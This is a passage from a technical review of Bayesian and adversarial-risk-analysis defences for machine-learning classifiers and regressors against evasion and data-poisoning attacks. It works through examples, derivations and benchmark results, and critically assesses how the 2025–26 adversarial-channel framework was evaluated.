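where μₙ holds the estimated coefficients, Λₙ measures how precisely the data determine them, and σ² is the noise variance. If both predictors equal 1, the predicted value is close to 1. Moving the input by a distance of about 0.9 is enough to raise the prediction to 3. The variance barely changes, from about 1.003 to 1.005, because the defender has enough data to know the coefficients well and nearly all of her uncertainty is noise. She gets a badly wrong prediction with the usual error bar. To double the variance, the attacker would have to supply an input at a distance of about 26 from the origin, which is unlike anything in the data.

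The predictive uncertainty of classifiers and neural networks can vary sharply from one input to the next, which gives an attacker more room to change it. Arce and colleagues report that their attacks on this uncertainty were notably effective. If a defender sends uncertain cases to human experts, an attacker could overwhelm the experts by raising the uncertainty of many harmless inputs, or could keep a malicious input from reaching them by lowering its uncertainty.

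*Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) briefly proposes an approach similar to ARA as future work. A defender who doesn't know which prediction the attacker is aiming for could put a distribution on his target. In a linear regression, each target implies a particular change to the input, so she would obtain a distribution over altered inputs, which she could use to update her beliefs about the model.

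### Defences against poisoning

ARA has produced little for a defender whose training data may be poisoned. The closest work is the hypothesis test of González-Ortega and colleagues, which corrects for tampering with the data behind a conclusion, but only when that conclusion is a choice between hypotheses. In November 2026, Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas wrote that existing Bayesian defences model the attacker through an adversarial channel and address evasion, and they called an extension to poisoning "a natural next step". The attacks in their paper could serve as the model of the opponent in such an extension.

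Such a defence would need to consider which original data sets an attacker might have altered to produce the one she received. Suppose she has 6 spam emails, one of which contains the word from the earlier example, and she thinks there is an even chance that somebody deleted two more that contained it. Her estimate of the word's frequency should then be about 0.33, halfway between 0.25 (if nothing was deleted) and 0.4 (if the two emails were). With realistic data she doesn't know how many observations are missing or what they contained, so there are far more possible originals than for a single altered email.

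Removing duplicates stops the copying attack, but Carreau and colleagues point out that real data often contain genuine duplicates, and that an attacker can choose to only delete data, which is much harder to notice.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a Bayesian defence that doesn't use ARA. It fits a Bayesian linear regression and rejects training points according to where they fall within its predictive variance. Unlike most earlier defences, it doesn't require the defender to know what share of the data is poisoned. They found that it improved on earlier methods when the attack was stealthy and there were many poisoned points, while some earlier defences left the model worse off than no defence. BayesClean doesn't model the attacker's goals, and because it works by removing suspicious points, it can't restore observations that an attacker has deleted.

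### Reading the attacks as audits

An analyst who faces no attacker can still ask, as an attacker would, how few observations must be removed to change a conclusion. Tamara Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager proposed a measure of this in 2020, and later work extended it to Bayesian analyses that rely on simulation. Carreau and colleagues suggest using their attacks for this purpose, as do Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas.

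The basic calculation needs only one analysis of the full data. Deleting observation i changes the posterior average of a quantity h(θ) by approximately

−Cov( h(θ), log p(Xᵢ|θ) ),

where the covariance is over the posterior. For the word that appears in 3 of 8 spam emails, the formula predicts that each deleted email with the word lowers the mean by 0.06.

| Emails deleted | Predicted mean | Actual mean |
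|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The approximation deteriorates because each deletion changes the posterior, and with it the influence of the remaining observations. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas found the same effect on a larger scale. For the Meuse soil samples, a method that ranked the sites only once did not bring the flooding coefficient to zero, even with 40 deletions. Of the three methods that recalculated as they deleted sites, one needed 30 deletions to reach zero, but the other two came close with 20. Deleting the 20 sites that individually gave the strongest support for a flooding effect was also clearly less effective. An auditor who ranks observations once, or looks only at obvious outliers, can therefore overestimate how robust a result is.

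There are about 5 × 10²⁴ ways to choose 20 sites from 152, too many for any auditor to check, so all of these methods are searches that may miss the best set. Anyone can confirm a successful search by repeating the analysis without the deleted observations, but a smaller or better-chosen set may still exist after a search fails. An audit by deletion also doesn't test for altered values, so a conclusion that holds after the loss of any 20 records could still change if every record were slightly wrong in the same direction.

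## One probability model for defences in operation and in training, 2025 to 2026

The 2020 work used separate arguments for correcting predictions and for training networks. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, derive both kinds of defence from an explicit probability model, for regression as well as classification. The formulas and results here come from their June 2026 revision.

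Arce and colleagues were motivated partly by a fault in a Bayesian method that Ye and Zhu published in 2018. The method alternates between sampling model parameters that lower the loss on attacked data and sampling attacked data that raise it. Arce and colleagues prove that no joint distribution has both sampling distributions as its conditionals, so the procedure has no valid posterior to converge to. The first step makes high-loss combinations of parameters and data less probable, while the second makes them more probable.

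### The adversarial channel

The attacker enters both models as an adversarial channel, p(x'|x, θ), which is the probability that he turns the clean input x into x'. It can depend on the parameters θ because an attacker who has access to the model will fit his changes to it. The defender chooses the channel, and Arce and colleagues describe several kinds:

- Gaussian noise around the clean input.
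- An attack algorithm such as PGD, with noise added to its output or a prior over its settings.
- A mixture of such attacks, each with its own probability.
- A neural network that learns to produce damaging changes.

An ARA forecast would also qualify, since the choices of a simulated attacker form a distribution over x'.

### Inferring the clean input

Like AB-ACRA, the reactive defence corrects the predictions of a model trained on clean data. When x' arrives, the defender now averages over the original input and the model's parameters together:

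p(y|x', D) = ∫∫ p(y|x, θ) p(x, θ|x', D) dx dθ.

The label probability depends on the original input x, not the attacked input x', because the model assumes that an attack does not change the relationship between x and the label. AB-ACRA's averaging formula relies on the same assumption, which fails when attackers have a reason to alter inputs from only one class.

The received input tells her something about both unknowns. For fixed parameters, Bayes' rule gives p(x|x', θ) ∝ p(x'|x, θ) p(x). It also makes parameter values more probable if they make x' more likely: p(θ|x', D) ∝ p(x'|θ) p(θ|D). To avoid modelling p(x), she uses her training inputs x₁, …, x_N as the possible originals, each equally likely beforehand. With draws θ₁, …, θ_S from the ordinary posterior, her prediction under one draw is

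pₛ(y|x') = Σᵢ p(x'|xᵢ, θₛ) p(y|xᵢ, θₛ) / Lₛ, where Lₛ = Σᵢ p(x'|xᵢ, θₛ).

The offline version averages these predictions equally. The online version, which follows the exact formula more closely, weights each one by Lₛ.

| Draw | p(x'∣A) | p(x'∣B) | Spam probability of A | Spam probability of B | Lₛ | Prediction for x' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
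| θ₂ | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The offline prediction is 0.51. The online prediction is 0.62, because the first draw makes the received input four times as probable and therefore gets four times the weight. If the channel did not depend on the model's parameters, as with plain Gaussian noise, every draw would have the same Lₛ and the two versions would give the same prediction.

Both versions need to evaluate p(x'|x, θ), which is possible for simple noise but not for most multi-step attacks. A defender who can only simulate the attack has to use something like the ABC sampler from 2020, and Arce and colleagues leave that problem open for high-dimensional inputs. Even with a simple channel, five parameter draws and 100 stored images, classifying one digit took 2,470 milliseconds instead of 1.6.

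### Treating each label as the product of an unseen attack

The proactive defence moves the channel into training. Its model assumes that an attacker altered each clean training input xᵢ into some unseen x'ᵢ, and that the label yᵢ came from x'ᵢ. The probability of a label given the clean input is then an average over possible attacks:

r(y|x, θ) = ∫ p(y|x', θ) p(x'|x, θ) dx'.

Multiplying these terms by the prior gives the robust posterior, p_R(θ|D) ∝ p(θ) Πᵢ r(yᵢ|xᵢ, θ). For a new input, the prediction is

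p_R(y|x', D) ≈ ∫ p(y|x', θ) p_R(θ|D) dθ.

In this model x' does belong inside the label probability, because labels come from attacked inputs. The formula is approximate because it leaves out the information x' gives about θ. After training, the defender classifies the received input directly, so she needs neither the training data nor a model of clean inputs.

The robust posterior has no closed form for a neural network. Arce and colleagues approximate it by variational inference, which picks the best member q(θ) of a simple family, such as independent normal distributions for all the weights. The standard criterion is to maximise

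E_q[ Σᵢ log r(yᵢ|xᵢ, θ) ] − KL(q ‖ p(θ)).

The first term contains the logarithm of an average over attacks, and a few simulated attacks give a biased estimate of that. They therefore replace it with the average of the logarithm:

E_q[ Σᵢ E( log p(yᵢ|x'ᵢ, θ) ) ] − KL(q ‖ p(θ)), where the inner average runs over attacks x'ᵢ on xᵢ.

By Jensen's inequality, the second expression is a lower bound on the first. To raise this bound, the defender draws a set of weights, simulates an attack on each image in a batch, and adjusts q to make the correct labels more probable.

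The replacement also changes which models score well. Suppose one model gives the true label a probability of 0.9 under half of the possible attacks and 0.1 under the rest, while a second gives it 0.5 under every attack. Both score log 0.5 = −0.69 under the original criterion. The replacement lowers the first model's score to −1.20 and leaves the second's at −0.69, which suits a defender who worries about the attacks that succeed.

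Arce and colleagues compared this objective with a tighter bound on MNIST. With 50 simulated attacks per image, accuracy under PGD was 0.83 with their objective and 0.74 with the tighter bound. With one attack per image, the two objectives are mathematically identical, yet the accuracies were 0.67 and 0.71. Some of the gap at 50 attacks may therefore also be due to chance.

### Why the two defences disagree

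Labels depend on clean inputs in the reactive model and on attacked inputs in the proactive model. Arce and colleagues use a model with a single predictor to prove that the reactive and proactive predictions generally differ.

This example uses our own numbers in place of the paper's symbols. The clean x is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the attacker adds noise with variance 1, and y equals 2x plus noise with variance 1. The defender has plenty of clean data and receives x' = 3.

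| Defence | Predicted y | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 3.0 | 3 |
| Proactive, original criterion | 4.0 | 1 |
| Proactive, replacement criterion | 3.0 | 1 |

The reactive defender infers that x was probably near 1.5, with variance 0.5, and doubles it. Her predictive variance includes her uncertainty about the original x. The proactive defender fits a line for use on attacked inputs. The original criterion gives a slope of 1.34, which is too steep. The replacement criterion, introduced to make the computation easier, amounts to ordinary regression on attacked copies. It gives the correct slope of 1 and so predicts better in this example. Its variance is too small only because the example fixes the noise at 1; a model that also learned the noise level would give a variance of 3.

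### Adversarial training and smoothing as limiting cases

Ordinary adversarial training follows from the proactive model if the defender puts all of the channel's probability on the worst permitted change, assumes a flat prior, and keeps only the most probable θ. The average r(y|x, θ) then reduces to the label probability at the worst input, and maximising the product of these probabilities over the training set is the same as minimising the sum of worst-case losses. If the defender still assumes the worst change but keeps the whole posterior, the result is a robust posterior that Sabanayagam and colleagues proposed in 2025.

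Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced in 2019, is a limiting case of the reactive model. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the received input x', classifies each, and returns the most common label. It follows from the model when the defender fixes θ, treats all clean inputs x as equally likely, and assumes that the channel adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The density of that noise depends only on the distance between x and x'. By Bayes' rule, the possible clean inputs therefore follow a Gaussian centred on x' with the same standard deviation, so averaging over them means averaging over noisy copies of x'.

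This derivation recovers the prediction rule but not the guarantee that leads people to use it. If a share p of the noisy copies receives the same label, with p above one half, no change to the input shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, that distance is 0.64. The guarantee covers an attacker who chooses the change deliberately, although the Bayesian derivation assumes one who adds random noise.

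The reactive defence also resembles adversarial purification, in which a generative model restores a corrupted input before classification. In 2022, Nie and colleagues used diffusion models for this, which remove noise step by step. Purification usually produces one restored input. In the example with two possible originals, restoring A under the first draw would give a spam probability of 0.9, while averaging over A and B gives 0.70.

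### Results on digits

The main experiments use a small Bayesian convolutional network on MNIST. The attacks limit the straight-line (L2) distance between the clean and altered images to 2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack can turn four black pixels white or change all 784 pixels by about 0.07. The strongest attack is PGD with 50 steps.

For the one-step channel, the defender moves an image along its normalised loss gradient and adds Gaussian noise:

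x' = x + ε ∇ₓL/‖∇ₓL‖ + η, with η normal.

The mixed channel adds only noise to 40% of images and splits the rest equally among three one-step attacks. One raises the loss, one uses an objective devised by Carlini and Wagner, and one raises the model's uncertainty. The adversarial-training baseline uses equal numbers of clean images and images altered by one-step attacks, without noise.

The table also gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the true label. It penalises confident mistakes heavily, and lower is better.

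| Defence | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, PGD | NLL, clean | NLL, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.14 | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| One-step attack with noise, no clean images | 0.84 | 0.58 | 2.90 | 5.62 |
| One-step attack with noise, half clean | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Mixed attacks | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Learned attacks, half clean | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 4.64 |
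| Offline reactive | 0.87 | 0.77 | 10.18 | 10.71 |
| Online reactive | 0.89 | 0.81 | 3.46 | 4.10 |

The online reactive defence kept the most accuracy under PGD but lost seven points on clean images, where the mixed channel lost none.

The mixed and half-clean models are well calibrated on clean data, as Arce and colleagues say, but no model's probabilities were useful under PGD. The best defence scored 2.88, which is worse than the 2.30 from giving each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 without looking at the image.

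They attribute the reactive defences' loss of clean accuracy to oversmoothing, meaning that the average blurs the classes together, but the NLL suggests that the online defence's errors were too confident for that. A correct top label among ten has a probability of at least 0.1, so its NLL is at most 2.3. For the online defence to average 3.46 on clean images with 11% errors, the NLL of its errors must have averaged about 13, which corresponds to giving the true digit a probability of less than one in 300,000.

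A more likely cause is that one stored image gets nearly all the weight. If two attacked training images lie at squared distances of 50 and 55 from the received image, and the channel noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the nearer one gets about 22,000 times as much weight. The defence then behaves like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar example with no uncertainty.

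A further experiment tested whether the models' uncertainty could still filter out unfamiliar images. The test set combined digits with pictures of clothing. The attacker made the digits look uncertain and the clothing look certain, and the defender discarded the half of the images with the highest uncertainty. The mixed and learned channels beat both reactive defences at every attack strength.

### Results on regression

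For regression, Arce and colleagues predicted wine quality and the energy needs of buildings. The table shows the root-mean-square error, again with attacks of size 2.

| Defence | Wine, clean | Wine, PGD | Energy, clean | Energy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 15.19 | 2.32 | 8.55 |
| Adversarial training | 0.76 | 6.46 | 2.41 | 6.26 |
| Mixed attacks | 0.74 | 1.09 | 2.27 | 2.93 |
| Learned attacks, half clean | 0.79 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 3.71 |
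| Offline reactive | 1.13 | 1.15 | 2.85 | 2.98 |
| Online reactive | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2.96 | 3.19 |

The negative log-likelihood on attacked wine data was 149 without a defence, 22.9 with adversarial training, 1.77 with mixed attacks and 1.34 with learned attacks.

Both reactive defences had stable errors on Wine, but even without an attack those errors were larger than the error from always predicting the average quality score. That error would be about 0.9, because the scores in the public data have a standard deviation below 0.9, or 1 if the analyst had standardised the scores first.

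The advantage over an undefended model also did not hold on every data set. On a third data set, of California house prices, PGD raised the undefended model's error to 0.43 and the mixed-attack model's to 0.52. Learned attacks gave 0.41.

### Uncertainty about the attacker, or a better training recipe?

Adding noise to the one-step attack used in training raised accuracy under PGD from 0.14 to 0.67. Arce and colleagues attribute the gain to the stochastic channel, which represents the defender's uncertainty about the attack. But noise is also known to remedy a well-known weakness of one-step training, which could explain the gain.

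The weakness is catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of resistance to multi-step attacks. The term comes from *Fast is better than free* (2020), where accuracy under PGD fell to 0% on the training data. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes it to overfitting to the weak attack used in training. In its example, accuracy under PGD fell sharply around the thirteenth pass through the data, while accuracy under the one-step attack rose sharply.

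de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, prevented the collapse by adding strong random noise to each image before the attack step and not clipping the result back to the permitted set. Their method matched or beat the best previous remedy at a third of the cost. It is not a complete cure, since *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that it still fails at larger attack sizes. The noisy one-step channel is a close relative. It too adds unclipped noise, although after the step instead of before it.

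Some evidence doesn't fit a collapse, however. A collapsed network typically still resists one-step attacks, but the adversarial-training baseline scored only 0.44 against them. Collapse is also less common with L2 limits than with limits on each pixel, according to *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025). Arce and colleagues also trained a second baseline on multi-step PGD, which avoids the usual cause of collapse. Its clean accuracy was 0.95, but under PGD at size 2 it scored 0.15, almost the same as the first baseline.

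They conclude that the choice of baseline doesn't affect their findings. But 0.15 is very low for multi-step training. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), an ordinary network with L2 adversarial training had 99.2% clean accuracy on MNIST and 69.2% accuracy under L2 attacks of size 2. An image counts towards the 69.2% only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in a set, some with ten or more restarts. That accuracy is about the same as the mixed channel's 0.70, which was measured against PGD alone.

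This isn't a controlled comparison, because the 2019 network was larger and not Bayesian. The attack size used in training may also matter. The second baseline still scored 0.77 at size 1 but fell to 0.41 at 1.5, as expected of a network trained at about size 1, the size that Arce and colleagues give for other models. Even so, much of the large gap between the stochastic channels and adversarial training is due to a weak baseline.

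Noise accounts for most of the gain, roughly the rise from 0.14 to 0.67. Mixing three attack objectives adds another 0.03. Mixing objectives is closer to what a defender would mean by uncertainty about her attacker, but the 0.67 figure has a standard deviation of 0.06, so the additional increase may not be real.

Noise can also help for reasons unrelated to the attacker's strategy. De Jorge and colleagues found that it smooths the loss surface. It also pushes training images further from the originals. Across 784 pixels, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a typical length of 2.8, which is longer than the test attack.

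Two more training runs would help separate the explanations. One would add the same noise to clean images without any attack. The other would vary the attacker's step size and objective at random but add no noise. If the second run did nearly as well as the mixed channel, that would be good evidence for modelling the attacker's uncertainty itself.

### Attacks that fit the defence

A randomised defence can look stronger than it is when the attack used to test it doesn't account for the randomness. A Bayesian neural network that draws new weights for each prediction gives the attacker a different gradient every time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes the remedy, expectation over transformation, in which the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws at every step. If the useful part of the gradient has length 1 and the random part has length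 5, averaging 100 draws cuts the random part to about 0.5.

*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) notes that researchers who propose a random defence now have to show that it doesn't merely hide the gradient. Showing this takes considerable computation, so *Purify++* (2023), which defends images with a diffusion model, ran its adaptive tests on only 512 images.

Arce and colleagues call their attacks white-box but don't say how many weight draws the attacker averages, or whether the attacker's gradient passes through the reactive correction. The second point matters for the 0.81. If the attacker differentiated only the underlying network, the attack targeted a model that the defender wasn't using. If the attacker differentiated through the correction, the gradient may have been close to zero, because tiny changes to x' hardly affect the outcome when one stored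 image has nearly all the weight. An attacker who knew this could instead move the digit towards a stored image of another class. The defence could be as good as it looks, since nearest-neighbour classifiers may well resist small changes, but PGD is a poor test of this.

The mixed channel also needs testing against attacks that use no gradients. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* also trained networks on several kinds of attack at once. Nearly all of them kept their accuracy above 50% on MNIST under gradient attacks, but many did much worse once the test included a gradient-free attack. The framework's experiments include only gradient attacks. PGD is by far the strongest of these. It cut the undefended network's accuracy to 0.06, while a combined attack on accuracy and uncertainty left it at 0.53.

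### Larger images and outside tests

Some researchers consider MNIST too easy for testing defences, but *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) argues against abandoning it, because defending against several kinds of perturbation at once is hard even on MNIST. The June 2026 revision added CIFAR-10, with attacks of size 1 in training and size 2 in testing.

| Defence | Shallow network, clean | Shallow network, PGD | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD |
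|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Adversarial training | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Mixed attacks | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Learned attacks | – | – | 0.76 | 0.58 |

On the deeper network, ResNet-18, adversarial training never exceeded about 40% accuracy, even on clean images. Arce and colleagues attribute this to an unoptimised set-up, so the ResNet-18 comparison is weak evidence about the methods. On the shallow network, where adversarial training worked, the mixed channel led by six points.

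The shallow results look too good compared with those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Bunzel (2026) surveyed in July in *VanillaBench*. The leaderboard's 20 CIFAR-10 models for L2 attacks averaged 76.4% at size 0.5, and the best reached 87.3%. If the pixel scales were the same, a shallow network would have beaten the average leaderboard model against changes four times as large. A different scale or a weak attack might explain this. The adversarially trained network did slightly better against 50-step PGD (0.73) than against a single step (0.71), although extra steps should make an attack stronger. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* lists standard precautions, including checking that attacks have converged, using varied attacks and adapting them to the defence.

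On ImageNet, the best leaderboard model was 62.1% accurate under AutoAttack with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. Bunzel found that robustness still reduced accuracy on clean images. The 30 robust ImageNet models scored on average 8.5 points below ordinary networks of the same design. The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

Testing with PGD alone would have made such models look more robust. In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues published scores for further robust ImageNet classifiers. For eleven of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD. The framework has no published ImageNet or AutoAttack results.

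The framework's mixture channels might be most useful when the defender doesn't know the type of attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When each model faced its worst attack, accuracy fell below random guessing. A mixture channel could cover several of those attacks in training, but nobody appears to have tried this on that benchmark. No other research group appears to have evaluated the framework on its own data either. In November 2026, Naveiro and colleagues still cited the framework as a preprint.

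### What the channel no longer contains

Arce and colleagues call the channel the adversary's "mixed strategy", a term for a player's random choice among actions. In an equilibrium, a player mixes only among actions that serve him equally well. In the mixed channel, the defender instead sets the shares, at 40% for unattacked images and 20% for each attack, regardless of how much the attacker would gain from an attack.

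As the methods moved to larger inputs, their models of the attacker became simpler.

| Method | Input | What determines the simulated attack |
|---|---|---|
| ACRA, 2018 | 54 word indicators | Gains, costs, attitude to risk and beliefs about detection |
| AB-ACRA, 2020 | 76 malware features | Utilities and beliefs, with one simulated decision per draw |
| Training method, 2020 | Digit images | The defender's loss, with random step size and number of steps |
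| Channels, 2025–26 | Digits, colour photographs | The defender's loss or uncertainty, plus noise, or a network that learns to raise her loss |

The later attackers also know more, since those simulated in the attack-based channels see the model's parameters and usually the true label. Gallego and colleagues rejected the assumption of common knowledge, but in these channels the attacker has no hidden aims for the defender to forecast, because it is assumed to want whatever hurts the defender.

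That may be a sensible precaution for images, where few defenders could say what an attacker would gain or lose by altering one, but it is wasteful where defenders can. A bank knows that fraudsters want to pass fraudulent payments off as honest ones and have no reason to do the reverse. A channel that raises the loss on every payment also trains the model against customers who disguise honest payments as fraud. Training the model to resist this attack, which nobody wants to make, may reduce its accuracy.

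The framework would allow a better channel. For each fraudulent payment in the training set, the bank could sample the fraudster's gain, his costs and his belief about detection, apply the alteration that suits him best, and leave honest payments alone. The proactive defence needs only samples from the channel, so the bank wouldn't need a formula for it. The gradient method assumes that the simulated attack varies smoothly with the model's parameters. A choice among separate options doesn't, but the bank could hold each attack fixed while it updates the model, as ordinary adversarial training does. Arce and colleagues don't test such a channel, so their experiments can't show how much a forecast of the attacker's aims would add to noise and gradients.
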